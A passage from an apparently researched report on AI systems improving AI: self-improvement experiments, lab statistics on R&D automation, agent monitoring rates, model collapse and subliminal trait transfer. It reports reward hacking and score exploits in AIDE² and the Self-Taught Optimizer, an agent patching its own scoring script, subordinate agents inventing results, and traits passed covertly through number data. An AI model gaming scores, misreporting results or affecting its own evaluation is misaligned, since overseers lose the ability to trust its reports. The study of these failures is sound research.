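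or about 5%. (If "23% faster" means that it took 23% less time, the share is a little over 4%.) Even if the component had become infinitely fast, training would have been only about 5% shorter. Halving the training time through savings of this size would take 69 of them, each cutting 1% from what remained.

Of the early experiments, AlphaEvolve comes closest to a loop that includes weights, because it runs on Gemini models and made training them 1% cheaper. That saving can be worth a lot of money on a large training run. The feedback is very weak, though, because the next model is slightly cheaper to train but no better at improving software.

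The gain also applies only to software that uses the same component. The search method can be reused, and mathematicians have applied it to many other problems, but each new problem needs its own evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months of effort working out which goals and scores would lead it to valid solutions.

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, gave an agent the training code of a small language model, about 630 lines of Python. The agent changes the code, trains the model for five minutes, checks whether the result is better, and keeps or discards the change (Karpathy, 2026). The time limit makes the runs comparable, because a change that needs more computation must still produce a better model within the same five minutes.

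Kahn's *'The Karpathy Loop'* (2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model than the one used to select them. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), a blog post about his results, reports that the time needed to train the larger model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. That is a reduction of 11%, or about 0.6% per change if they contributed equally. Gains this small can easily be luck in a single five-minute run, so the most important part of the result is that the changes also helped on a larger model.

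Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the family of methods that includes neural architecture search. He replied that the older searches were "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can use the internet. He is right that nobody had to give the agent a list of operations to choose from, but it still relied on people for ideas. In a 2026 Hacker News exchange with achierius, Karpathy said that a second round had cut training time from 1.80 to 1.65 hours after he told the agent to look for inspiration in another project, where people compete to train a similar model quickly. The agent tried new architecture features and settings, some of which worked.

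The company Prime Intellect saw the same pattern when it ran agents on a version of that competition. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with their own ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. One model kept stopping, while another could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

Karpathy's agent was also improving a different and much less capable model, so nothing it found made the agent better at the next round.

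### An agent that improves a research agent

AIDE², from Weco AI, tries to improve the research agent itself. Weco reported the results in July 2026, and Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe them in full in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. They all work at Weco, which sells a research agent, and the results are self-reported.

The system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent running on Gemini 3 Flash works on tasks such as training a model to a target or improving another agent's prompts, with a fixed budget in dollars for each task. It sees a public score as it works and finally submits one solution. In the outer loop, a second agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 rewrites the code of the first. The grade of a rewritten agent a is

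g(a) = average over all tasks of the hidden score of its submitted solution

and the rewrite replaces the current best agent only if this grade is higher. The hidden score uses data that the inner agent never sees, so tricks that work only on the public score shouldn't help. The fixed budget rules out gains from simply spending more, a possible explanation for part of the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvement.

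In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, seven of which beat the best version so far. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two more runs produced two and four accepted rewrites. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks that were not used to select it. One of them, making a weather model's forecasts more accurate, was unlike any of the tasks used for selection. This is better evidence of transfer than most of the earlier experiments provided.

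Many of the changes were sensible engineering. The first agent always refined its best solution and put its entire history into every prompt. The final agent switches between five strategies and reads a short summary of its history, which made the prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. Shorter prompts leave money for more attempts within the same budget.

Newsletters emphasized the contrast between eight days and two years. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) described the result as beating two years of hand-tuning in about a hundredth of the time. But the eight-day run built on those two years of work. The agent in the outer loop was the one that Weco's engineers had spent them on, and the agent it rewrote began as a simplified version of an earlier Weco design.

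The engineers' agent also did all the rewriting in the eight-day run, so the improved agents never worked on improving AIDE² themselves. The run resembles the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the first agent makes all the changes. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge this and propose an "ignition test", which puts an improved agent in the outer loop and checks whether it does the job better than the agent that produced it. They ran three 50-step trials with each agent. The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The improved agent seemed to reach that level in about half as many steps, but three trials are too few to tell, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They say a decisive test would be prohibitively expensive.

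They also found less reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. They asked agents to write faster routines for graphics chips, showed them the speed of each routine on its own, and then checked how much of the speedup remained in a real training run. The first agent reward-hacked in 55% of cases, the last in 32%, and the engineers' agent in 39%. (In July, The Innermost Loop gave 63% and 34% for the first and last agents.) The percentages come from 38 cases, so the last agent reward-hacked in only three fewer cases than the engineers' agent. The fall from 21 cases to 12 between the first and last agents is more convincing, though the sample is still small.

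### Choosing the target and judging the result

| Experiment | What the program could change | What stayed fixed | Where the score came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | Its own improver program | GPT-4 | Accuracy on problems that researchers chose |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own tools, prompts and workflow | The model; the rules of the search | Public coding benchmarks |
| AlphaEvolve | A program for a given problem | Its own models and search procedure | An evaluator, usually the user's |
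| Karpathy's experiment | A small model's training code | The agent | The small model's error after five minutes |
| AIDE² | A research agent's scaffold | Both models; the agent doing the rewriting | Hidden data for tasks that Weco chose |

No agent in the table updated its own weights. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent could in principle rewrite the script that trains its model, but they left this out because of the computation required. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that a scaffold can help a model use much more of its ability. But the model limits how much a scaffold can help, as the failures with GPT-3.5 showed.

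Scores could also rise without any real improvement. In an early version of the Self-Taught Optimizer, some programs achieved an "accuracy" of over 1,000%. The scoring code counted matches between predictions and correct answers and divided by the number of answers, but it didn't check the predictions' layout. Comparing a column of 100 predictions with a row of 100 answers, for instance, gives 10,000 comparisons. If half of them match, the result is 5,000/100, or 5,000%. A search that keeps whatever scores highest will favour such programs even if nobody intends it to.

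A more ambiguous case arose in AIDE², where the hidden scoring script for one task crashed on every test if a single test failed. The final agent included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired the broken test instead of exploiting it. Still, the repair could raise the grade without making the agent better at research, and it means that the agent's code could affect its own scoring. Another accepted change, a rule against choosing solutions with lucky scores, never altered a choice in the runs the researchers checked. Gains on separate benchmarks suggest that the agent did improve overall, but the grade alone wouldn't have shown which changes were responsible.

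Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, has two objections to the idea that AI can already improve itself without people. Schlak (2026) reports them in the Der Spiegel article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, from a conversation in June, shortly before Yang was due to start at OpenAI. His first objection is that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, whereas a truly autonomous system would need only the overall goal and would divide it into smaller tasks itself.

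This objection applies to all five experiments. Researchers or users chose the target and the score, which could take months in AlphaEvolve's case. The agents had more freedom in how they pursued the target. Nobody told the Darwin Gödel Machine to build a better editing tool or AIDE² to shorten its prompts. People no longer have to specify each improvement, which is a real change from neural architecture search.

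Yang's second objection is that AI is not good enough at evaluating its own results, and he calls verification "the real gap". If a system can't tell whether its latest change was good, the loop may stop after one round. The successful experiments avoid this problem by using tests, timing measurements or hidden data instead of the model's own assessment. That supports Yang's diagnosis, but it also means poor self-assessment needn't stop progress on parts of AI development that have a good external test.

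Jeff Clune, who co-created the Darwin Gödel Machine, is more optimistic. He told Der Spiegel that solutions exist for all the obstacles and only need refining. He has a financial interest in that view because he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised more than $650 million to pursue the idea.

Much depends on how long a good test takes. Discarding about 680 of 700 changes was practical for Karpathy's agent because each test took five minutes. If each test required a month of training, 700 tests in a row would take 58 years. Karpathy proposes having many agents try ideas on small models, then testing the most promising ones on larger and larger models. His 20 remaining changes still helped when moved from a small model to a somewhat larger one, though that model still took only about two hours to train.

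## 2025–2026: how much of AI development is done by AI

Only a few companies train models at the largest scale, and most of the evidence about how much AI helps them comes from their own records. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish figures on AI R&D automation, the share of AI development work that AI systems do. Both companies sell coding agents, so they benefit commercially from impressive figures, though both attach substantial warnings to theirs.

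### Lines of code

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from the low single digits before it released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines merged into production code that its software can trace to Claude. It considers this count conservative because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines are also machine-generated. Its leaders' estimates of 90% or more also include scripts and experimental code.

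The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, the other 20% would be 1.6 times everything the engineer merged per day in 2024. If Claude wrote 90%, the rest would be 0.8 times the 2024 amount. Engineers probably aren't still writing that much by hand (one employee had written no code personally for about five months), so much of the remainder may also come from machines. Still, AI's share of the code is a poor measure of how much human work has gone away, because AI can reach 80% largely by adding to the total.

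Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes benefit customers, but they don't necessarily speed up development of the next model.

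Google's public statements are less detailed. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In April 2025 he put the share at well over 30%, and that June he estimated that AI had made Google's engineers about 10% faster. These figures are dated, since they come from a time when AI mostly suggested code for people to accept. They are still useful because they show that the estimated gain in speed was much smaller than the share of code AI generated.

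### Agent hours and the 26% figure

OpenAI also measures how long its agents run, in agent-workdays of eight hours of continuous work by one agent. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The ratio had first passed one-to-one in June or later. By October the figure was 5.7 per researcher per day, up from 0.5 in May. The median researcher's use of agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, rose from just over $600 a day in mid-August to about $2,400 in October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports that agent output for the typical research employee grew 124-fold between December and August.

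These figures measure effort, and OpenAI's November report lists agent use under "inputs". An agent can add a full agent-workday to the total by watching a training run overnight or by spending eight hours on a dead end. Even a 124-fold increase in what agents write could therefore come with only a modest increase in what researchers learn.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index, which rates how automated the company's work is on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company built the index by examining Slack messages and other internal records. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, with a person supervising, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least "collaborated" on more than 90% of the work, and none of the measured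 areas was fully autonomous.

AI may have taken over a quarter of what people used to do, but the index can also rise from 1% to 26% because the company takes on new work. Suppose a team has 100 tasks and Claude leads one of them. If the team adds 34 tasks that it would never have attempted without Claude, and Claude leads them all, its share is 35 out of 134, or 26%, and people are doing as much as before. The index can also easily miss work that leaves no written trace, such as a decision made in conversation, which is probably the work that AI does least. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks.

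In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, with automatic systems doing most of the monitoring. One system checks every action before the agent takes it, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second reviews the records afterwards and flags around 100,000 a week, or one to two in every thousand, for further automatic review. It passes about 50 of those to people. These figures imply 50 to 100 million records a week, so at most about one in a million reaches a person by this route. Engineers see much more of the agents' work when they use the results, but they don't see the steps that produced it.

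### Whether the agents succeed

Success on whole tasks is a better measure of AI's contribution than lines of code or hours. The "research intern" that OpenAI announced in September is supposed to handle even jobs that would take a skilled person several days, but the company's definition doesn't include a success rate. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on only 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so the intern presumably fails at most jobs of several days unless somebody helps. OpenAI's claim can still be true, because an agent that sometimes finishes a three-day task, or finishes it with help, is useful.

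For its September report, OpenAI had an AI agent judge whether each task had succeeded and estimate how long it would have taken a person. The report left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those tasks are probably harder to check, and if agents also fail at them more often, the published success rates are too high.

Changes in what researchers delegate are a bigger difficulty. They may explain part of the rise in unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks, from 23% in March to 46% in October, because the rate depends heavily on the kind of work:

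| Kind of task | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving tasks involve running a finished model and delivering its answers to users. Even with no improvement in the agents, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% if monitoring grew from one-fifth to three-fifths of the tasks researchers delegate, with serving making up the rest. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed in this way. According to its September report, technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of task at the top of the table, were the uses of agents that grew most notably between January and August, apart from code. The change in mix is unlikely to explain the whole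 rise, since the models also improved on outside tests over the same months, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the rise it explains.

Anthropic publishes a similar measurement for Claude Code. A Claude model reads each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. One such session dealt with a routine upgrade that had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation. Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible in about two hours, a task that would normally have taken two to three days.

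The 76% and OpenAI's 35% aren't comparable. One company sorts tasks by how open-ended they are and the other by how long a person would need, and they count successes differently. Because an AI judge looks for corrections in the session, it may also miss errors the user hasn't noticed yet. The trend is more informative than the level, as long as the judge's standards stay the same.

### Goals that come with a score

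Controlled tests avoid the problem of changing tasks. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

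A speed-up this large is possible only because the starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement. Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a real-world training speed-up. AlphaEvolve, working on code that experts had already tuned, shortened Gemini's training by only about 1%. The test does show that models now far exceed people at this kind of optimization, where the goal is fixed and each attempt quickly gets a score.

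Anthropic's most ambitious experiment gave agents an open problem in AI safety and left them to design the research. The question was whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, which is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The experiment had a floor, the performance of the weak supervisor alone, and a ceiling, the performance of the strong model when trained on correct answers. The score was the share of the gap that a method recovered:

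share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, for example, a method that reached 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. Claude agents that proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with each other recovered 97%. In the hypothetical example, these results would correspond to 64.6% and 79.4% accuracy.

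The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computation, or $22.50 per agent-hour. Two people working full time for a week would put in about 80 hours, so the agents had roughly ten times as much working time. Allowing this difference in effort is reasonable, because running many agents at once is one of the main attractions of automated research, but it limits the comparison.

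The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Anthropic's summary doesn't explain why. One plausible explanation is that a long search against a single score finds methods that suit the particular models and data behind it, much as some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains were specific to one model. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents did design every experiment themselves, which goes well beyond Karpathy's agent editing one training program, and a method that works on small models is still worth testing on large ones. But the 97% figure doesn't measure how much work remains when a method fails at full scale.

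### Choosing the next step

Much of research is deciding what to try next, usually without a score to guide the choice. To test how well Claude does this, Anthropic picked 129 moments from sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers had used Claude Code on open-ended problems. At each moment, the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Anthropic gave various Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, with access to the session's outcome, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. Proposals from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, were judged better 51% of the time, and those from Mythos Preview 64%.

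Every moment in this set was one where the researcher had chosen badly, so these percentages don't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview wins 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second, it would beat a researcher more than half the time overall only if more than 68% of the researcher's choices were bad, which seems unlikely for professional researchers.

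The improvement between the two models is better evidence, since both were tested on the same moments. With 129 cases, chance could move each percentage by about eight points either way, so the 13-point rise is probably real but could be much smaller or larger. A model that does better than people mainly where they have gone wrong could also be valuable as a second opinion, if the researcher could tell which moments those were.

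OpenAI also asked its researchers who came up with the ideas behind two of its models, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released on 18 November. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that researchers in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after pretraining, and in safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

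This evidence is a handful of recollections about which idea was central, and people may be reluctant or eager to credit a tool. It is still the most direct evidence available on AI's part in designing a leading model, and it suggests that AI's contribution was real, recent and limited to one part of the work. OpenAI's researchers don't agree that this contribution will stay small. One told the company that they had better judgement than the agents about which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

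### Two research papers that failed

The most careful outside test of open-ended research came in the summer of 2026. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has drifted from what the model expects. The papers weren't public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The papers' original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results.

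Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, full access to the web, graphics chips for experiments and $3,000 to spend on the model. Both authors rejected the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One found the choice of experiments "bizarre". The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals, seen them fail, and concluded that no such signal could work.

The agents could do the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished papers, although nine of the eleven collaborators who gave predictions beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Their first hypotheses were also sensible, and resembled the ones the human authors had started with. But they responded poorly when early tests went badly. The agent working on personas had planned around 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach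 after five. The other tried six approaches, discarded all of them within 14 hours based on small tests, and spent most of the remaining time documenting the failure. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Feedback didn't fix the papers. Each agent could send its draft to a reviewer, another AI agent that saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The reviewer raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they needed to start again with a better experiment. The AI reviews were roughly right, if somewhat too generous, and the agents couldn't make use of them. Yang, who calls verification "the real gap" in self-improvement, would instead expect an AI to misjudge its own work. Both papers were bad, however, so the reviewer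 might reject good papers too.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking by the agents. On five occasions a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented a result, but each time the lead agent, which had instructions to check, caught the error before it reached the final paper. This is encouraging for long chains of work.

The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The agents had six days, much less than the original authors had, but they left so much of their budget unused that more time probably wouldn't have helped. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose. To check whether the scaffold was to blame, the team gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. It found better data than the first agent had but otherwise failed in much the same ways, after using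 its whole budget in just over two days. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited its ability to do frontier AI research. The results describe mid-2026 and may already be out of date, since stronger models have appeared.

Both experiments gave agents an open research problem. The agents nearly closed the supervision gap, where they had a number to raise, but failed badly here, where Kirgis and colleagues gave them a question and left them to work out what would count as an answer. How much this matters depends on how much of AI development resembles each case. Anthropic argues that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies depends on open-ended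 research. If Anthropic is right, agents that can't write a good paper could still do most of the work of building a better model. But somebody would have to notice when a line of work has stopped producing results, and the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested were conspicuously bad at that.

Kirgis and colleagues also mention a claim closer to AI building AI. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train Luna, a smaller model, and had saved researchers several weeks. Luna isn't a successor in the sense used here, because its makers didn't intend it to surpass GPT-5.6 Sol, and people took part. The model's 81-page system card, the developer's report on its safety tests, doesn't mention the contribution, so outsiders can't tell which steps the AI carried out.

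### Whether progress has sped up

Employees at both companies believe AI makes them much more productive. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, and cites METR's finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

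*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes an OpenAI survey in which 101 members of its research organisation said what they would give up for three months to keep access to the best coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents is worth the whole team without them, agents multiply each person's output by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. This rough calculation assumes that output is proportional to headcount, and the answers depend on what people imagined using instead, which may have been older AI tools. But the result is well below four, and people may think harder about a trade than about how fast they feel.

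As with software releases, a fourfold gain in researchers' output would speed up AI progress by less than fourfold. For the pace to double, the gain would have to apply to two-thirds of the work that determines it. The rest includes training runs and experiments that wait for scarce chips. Anthropic has also found that human code review has become a new bottleneck.

Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, is the closest thing to a direct measure of the pace of AI progress. OpenAI's leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the index, while Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year for the field since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher; double the field's rate would be 28 points a year. This comparison doesn't establish that AI caused the difference, because it covers different models and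 periods and OpenAI's computing power has also grown. Progress might also have slowed without AI's help.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, likewise reports no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI. There could still have been a smaller speed-up, or a large one that didn't last. This finding is more informative than most of the company's other figures because it concerns how fast models improve rather than how much work goes into them. It also fits the other evidence reasonably well, since AI could write most of the code, lead a quarter of the tasks and make staff noticeably more productive without doubling the pace.

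Outsiders can check little of this. METR examined non-public data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain too. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

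### Evidence for each stage

The best evidence is stronger for some of Epoch AI's six stages of AI development than for others. The success rates in the table come from OpenAI, and the warnings above about task mix apply to them.

| Stage | Best evidence of automation | Evidence of its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Mythos Preview proposed a better next step in 64% of cases where an Anthropic researcher had gone astray | Models won only about 20% of cases where the researcher had chosen well; high-level planning is a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents write |
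| Design | Some OpenAI pretraining researchers credit Codex with ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra; Claude agents designed every experiment on weak supervision | Post-training and safety researchers credit people with all the core ideas; the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested couldn't recover when their first hypotheses failed |
| Build | Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code; agents succeed unaided on 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure | Success falls to 29% for training and evaluation environments |
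| Run | Agents succeed unaided on 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs | 35% for launching training runs; 25% for inference and serving code |
| Analyze | Agents succeed unaided on 58% of analysis tasks | Expert reviewers found that the conclusions of two agent-written papers didn't follow from the evidence |
| Communicate | Agents succeed unaided on 69% of communication tasks | Both agent-written papers were hard to follow and exceeded the page limit |

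## 2023–2026: self-copying tests and faults passed from model to model

A chain of AI-made systems is useful only if later systems keep the abilities and intended behaviour of earlier ones. A model trained on its predecessor's output can lose whatever the predecessor rarely produced. It can also pick up traits that nobody meant to pass on, much as Thompson's compilers inherited a fault that their source code didn't show. Copying a model avoids both problems because the copy has the same abilities and faults as the original. Several groups have tested whether AI systems can copy themselves.

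### Models that learn from their predecessors

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied series of models in which each learns only from text that the previous one wrote. They call the result model collapse. The models first lose information about rare cases, and in the late stage their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

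Rare cases disappear first because of chance. Suppose a fact appears once in a dataset of n sentences. A model that learned the dataset perfectly would produce that fact once in n sentences on average, so a new dataset of the same size leaves it out with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37%. Once the fact is missing from the data, no later model can learn it. A fact that appeared 100 times will almost certainly survive one generation.

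Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how fast such losses happen in simple models. A word that occurs m times in the original data has at least a 1 − e^(−m/k) chance of surviving k generations. A word that occurs ten times therefore has at least a 63% chance of surviving ten generations, but the guaranteed minimum falls to about 10% for 100 generations.

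A normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, shows how variety shrinks. Draw 100 numbers from one whose variance is 1. Fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. Then draw 100 numbers from the fitted distribution, fit again, and so on. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. Because that mean lies a little closer to them than the true mean does, the fitted variance comes out too small by a factor of (n − 1)/n on average. With 100 samples, that gives

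expected variance after k generations = 0.99ᵏ

or 99% of the original after one generation, 90% after ten and 37% after 100.

The standard correction for this is to divide by n − 1 instead of n. It keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still eventually shrinks to zero. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and rises and falls of equal size don't cancel out. A variance that rises by half and then falls by half ends at 75% of where it began. After 100 generations, a typical chain falls to about 36% of the original variance with the correction and about 13% without it. A few chains with large variances keep the corrected average at 100%.

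Suresh and colleagues find that the number of generations before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples in each generation. With a million samples per generation, collapse would take something like a million generations, far more than any developer will train, so sampling error alone is not much of a threat to a chain of large models.

Neural networks also make errors in learning, so Shumailov and colleagues tested one, OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on a collection of Wikipedia text and had it write a replacement collection to train the next generation. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, rose from 20 to 28 over the generations. This was a clear loss, but later generations still did much better than the original model, which scored 115 before training on the collection. When each generation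 also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

The set-up probably sped up the loss of rare text, because the models generated text by searching for highly probable continuations. Ordinary random sampling would have produced unusual sentences more often.

### Keeping the original data

Developers rarely throw away their old data when they train a new model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore compared replacing the data with adding to it. They trained small language models on a collection of simple children's stories, and each model wrote a new collection of the same size to train the next. Error on stories like the originals rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to them. With replacement, one eighth-generation model wrote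 about "Grandma's possibilitant".

The second group of models had more stories to learn from, so the researchers tested whether this explained the difference. They gave a third group equally large collections in which machine-written stories replaced all the originals. These models still got worse, though more slowly, so the original stories mattered beyond adding to the collection's size.

The team also analysed a much simpler case, in which each model fits a straight-line relationship to data from the one before. If the first model's error is one unit, the totals grow as follows:

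| Data for the i-th model | Error added in generation i | Total after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output, same amount each time | 1 | 100 |
| Only the previous model's output, i times as much | 1/i | 5.2 |
| The original data and all earlier models' output | 1/i² | 1.6 |

In the last row, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of the data, so its mistakes shift the fit by about 1/i as much and add about 1/i² as much squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however long the chain. The total in the second row grows slowly but without limit.

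This result contradicts the claim that training on model output must end in collapse, but some quality can still be lost. In the same study, models that generated pictures of faces slowly got worse even when the data accumulated, and stopped producing details such as glasses. The language models were also tiny, with at most 125 million weights. The "original" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which suggests that a fixed set of good data can keep a chain of models from collapsing even if people didn't write it.

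Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. In one case, two teams disagreed about the same graph, in which a model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, while the other said it wasn't because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, such as deleting all earlier data, but that the loss of rare data is a real threat. Two of the four researchers also worked on the study of children's stories, so their assessment isn't independent, but it is hard to dispute that deleting all earlier data is unrealistic.

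Developers have other remedies. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes work in which adding fresh real data in every round prevented collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) proposes using entropy, a measure of variety, to choose which synthetic images to train on, and reports better images and less collapse.

For code, filtering the training data with tests can do more than slow the decline. A successor trained only on answers that pass can become better than the model that wrote them, because the tests add information that model didn't have. But the tests protect only the qualities they measure, so code could keep passing them while becoming harder to read or less varied.

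There is less evidence about models that learn from several other models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that few researchers have studied the long-term effects of deliberately training models this way. This gap matters more than whether a model can train on its own output alone, because laboratories already use AI tools to write training environments.

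### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering for quality assumes that bad data look bad. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning, in which a student model took on a teacher model's trait from data that never mentioned it. Both models came from the same base model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely repeated the design:

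1. They instructed a teacher to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded any answer that contained something other than correctly formatted numbers, and kept 10,000.
3. They fine-tuned a student on those lists, which means that they trained an existing model a little further. The student never saw the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

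The student model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before this training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4%.

One proposed explanation is that a model's tendency to name an animal is linked to its tendency to produce certain numbers, so a model that learns to prefer those numbers also becomes more likely to name the animal. A model from a different base would presumably have different links, which would explain why the shared base matters.

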